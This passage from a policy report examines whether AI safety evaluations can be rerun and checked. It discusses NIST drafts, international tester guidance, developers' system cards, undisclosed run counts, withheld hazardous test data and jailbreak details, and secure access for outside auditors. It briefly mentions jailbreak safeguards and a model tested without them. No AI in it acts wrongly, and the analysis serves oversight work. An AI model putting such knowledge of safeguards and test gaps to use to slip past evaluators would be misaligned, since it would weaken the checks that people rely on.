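The Code leaves that decision to the developer, which could conclude that other evidence makes the model acceptable, explain this in its report and release the model. This flexibility is reasonable for red-team sessions but harder to defend for automated tests, because the developer usually could have saved the environment.

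Smaller checks during development, such as an automated test after a certain amount of training, do not have to meet Appendix 3. A developer that later relies on one of those results to justify a release should therefore rerun the test to the Appendix 3 standard.

### American drafts and undisclosed rules

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and preliminary, and says consistent practices for reproducibility are "only beginning to emerge". The comment period closed on March 31. As of early December, NIST had not announced a final version in its list of news about its AI testing work.

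In Princeton University's comment on the draft, the researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. The draft presents the number of trials per question as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty. It also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The researchers would make it a precondition for judging the safety of agents, because transcripts revealed wrong charges and refunds that were not visible in the overall scores. They also suggest that reliability thresholds should inform deployment decisions, as they do for aircraft systems.

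The Princeton researchers' first proposal is right for agents that act without supervision. For a quick comparison of two models on thousands of questions, one run of each may be enough, because adding questions often reduces uncertainty more than adding runs does.

NIST has since published other drafts. In August, NIST (2026) asked for comments on AI 200-2, a framework for testing and evaluating AI. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asked for comments on a draft about uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people do a task. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.) These studies are especially hard to repeat because participants learn from the task, so a second run needs new people.

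The White House announced in August that it had completed a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not disclose the document or the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Outsiders could not tell from the announcement whether the tests had to be repeatable.

### International guidance for outside testers

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies from nine countries and the EU. Its members agreed that tests should be "transparent and, in principle, repeatable", according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute. In July 2026 the Network completed its first detailed guidance, *Best Practice*, for independent organisations that test other companies'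 models.

The guidance asks testers to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and of the grader's work if a model did the grading. They should record the model version, the supplier, the settings and the commit hash that identifies the exact version of the test software. They should also label each log as coming from a debugging run, a development run or the final test. These labels help a reviewer spot extra runs of the final test if the tester kept every log.

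Testers should run each question several times and report the uncertainty. The guidance warns that answers vary even at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how the supplier batches requests. It also warns about degraded serving, in which a faulty engine, a wrong template or lower numerical precision makes a model perform worse than it should.

The guidance recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences to detect degraded serving. This works well when the tester wants to measure something new, but is less helpful for checking the developer's own claim. If a developer reports 90% and the tester gets 84%, the tester's copy of the model may be degraded, or the developer may have published its luckiest run. A tester who adjusts the set-up until the score reaches 90% will never discover that the published score was a lucky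 one. The two sides would have to compare logs to find the cause.

Testers also have to avoid tuning prompts on the questions they use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final test, but it notes that the number of questions matters more than the percentages. With 200 questions, this split leaves about 50 for the final test. For a model that gets 90% right, the standard error, which measures the likely size of chance errors, would rise from 2.1 percentage points with all 200 questions to 4.2 with 50.

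The guidance's most important omission is tests of agents, which it leaves out of scope along with red-teaming and uplift studies, although it notes that many of its practices apply to agents too. For agent reliability and the design of test environments, it refers readers to research papers, NIST's unfinished draft and a protocol from the evaluation organisation METR. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing complete applications, since these are what people use. For now, a company like the shop gets the least official help with its test's tools and environment, which are the parts that change most.

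### What developers report about their own tests

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on capabilities and safety, with each major model. To judge whether a rerun would give the same result, a reader needs to know how many times the developer ran the test and which version of the test it used.

The number of trials varies by test. OpenAI made five attempts at each flaw when it ran ExploitBench, and Microsoft averaged three runs for its web agents. Both are too few to give much assurance about any one task. Even if an agent passes a task in all three runs, its failure rate on that task could be as high as 63%.

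Research papers on agents often omit details needed to rerun their tests. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) scored how fully well-known papers described their tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older benchmarks with fixed questions averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers fully disclosed a container image identifiable by its digest. Ghaderi did all the scoring alone in a single pass, so another reader might get somewhat different averages.

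The tested version of an AI system often differs from the released version, sometimes for good reasons. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the additional safeguards it uses in production. The model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Customers' requests also pass through the safeguards, so an outsider who repeated the test on the public service could measure a different refusal rate even if neither side had made a mistake.

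Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use and blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a score on such tasks means little unless the card states which product was tested.

These details are easy to get wrong. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publishing it. Charts in three sections had the label "Mythos" instead of "Fable", and the card gave the setting at which Fable 5 performed best on one benchmark as "max effort" instead of "high effort". Anyone trying to reproduce that result from the first version would have used the wrong setting. The public list of corrections at least lets readers discover the error, and attaching a machine-written run record to each score would make such mistakes less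 likely.

OpenAI and Anthropic have responded to uncertain test results by adding or keeping protections. OpenAI, for example, paused work on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 could not help create novel chemical or biological weapons, partly because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses. It still released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards of its Fable models. It also temporarily chose a wider safety margin for jailbreaks.

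Keeping the safeguards makes the release depend less on the capability test, because they might still prevent misuse if Anthropic had underestimated the model's biological skills. But it also makes the release depend more on tests of the safeguards, so those tests most need to be rerunnable. The comparison with Mythos 5.1 also assumes that both models were tested under similar conditions.

### Why outsiders often cannot repeat a developer's test

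Outside evaluators often run a new test instead of repeating the developer's. Anthropic reports that external testing of Opus 5.5's ability to do AI research was consistent with its own conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the system card for Mythos 5.2 includes a METR report on the model's capabilities. A different test that reaches the same conclusion can be better evidence than a rerun, because it is less likely to repeat a mistake in the original design. However, it can't confirm a particular score or reveal that the developer left out bad runs.

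Developers keep many test questions secret so that future models can't learn the answers in training, but this also hides faults in the questions. Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder for others to scrutinise. Outsiders could check OpenAI's claim that many SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken because those tasks were public. If a private test had as many broken tasks, its owner might be the only one able to find them.

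Some tests contain material too dangerous to publish, such as questions about making biological weapons. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods while withholding hazardous test data and details of jailbreaks. An outsider could then examine how the test works but not run it. Developers also withhold parts of their own analysis, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions.

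Access to the model is another obstacle. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, the company isolated GPT-6 Astra and similar models more strictly during development and encrypted their checkpoints (saved copies). These precautions are sensible for a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws, but they make it harder to let an outsider test the same copy. Open-weight models largely avoid this obstacle because anyone can download and keep their weights. NIST's testing centre has assessed several from Chinese companies, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

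Reruns also cost money, especially for agents that work for hours. The French national institute for AI evaluation recommends first asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. An evaluator with a small budget would then rerun only the few tests whose results were closest to a release threshold.

### Secure access, retained models and signed records

An outside evaluator can rerun a test without receiving a copy of everything. Under the EU Code, developers can provide access through an online interface, at their premises or on hardware they supply. Developers must also give evaluators enough time, at least 20 business days for most tests, and a computing budget that covers reruns. They may not store or analyse an outside evaluator's inputs and outputs without permission, so the evaluator can keep its own questions secret.

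A developer is exempt from using outside evaluators if its model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It can also proceed without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then account for the added uncertainty.

A developer could give vetted outsiders access to a model to test it for hazardous skills. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes programmes through which organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply to use Mythos. An evaluator with such access could repeat tests that Fable's safeguards would block.

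NIST has begun to test AI models on questions that developers have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will start with models that process both images and text. Because NIST controls the test data, it can give a later model the same questions. Under NIST's rules for one of its public leaderboards, results include each model's name and a measure of uncertainty. A name alone would not show whether the supplier had since changed the model, so the record should also include the exact version.

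A developer could keep each released model for as long as it keeps the test documents. Storage is a minor expense, since a model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a single disk. Keeping an inference engine and chips that can run the model is harder, because a different engine can change the results. The developer would also have to guard the copy against theft, perhaps by encrypting it and splitting the key with an auditor so that neither could use the model alone.

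When a test ends, a developer can compute a digest of the test and all its traces, sign it and give it to an outside body. Anyone who later receives the files can recompute the digest and detect a change. The outside body does not need to see the secret questions until it checks them. The signature does not show that the results are correct, and checking it will not reveal a missing run unless the developer also numbered the runs in advance.

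American AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, but this does not in itself oblige anyone to rerun a test. An auditor who receives only a system card can check whether the company followed its stated procedure, but not whether the scores are right. To check the scores, the auditor would need the run records, a working copy of the test environment and access to the exact model the company released. The auditor would also need permission to publish a result that differs from the company's.
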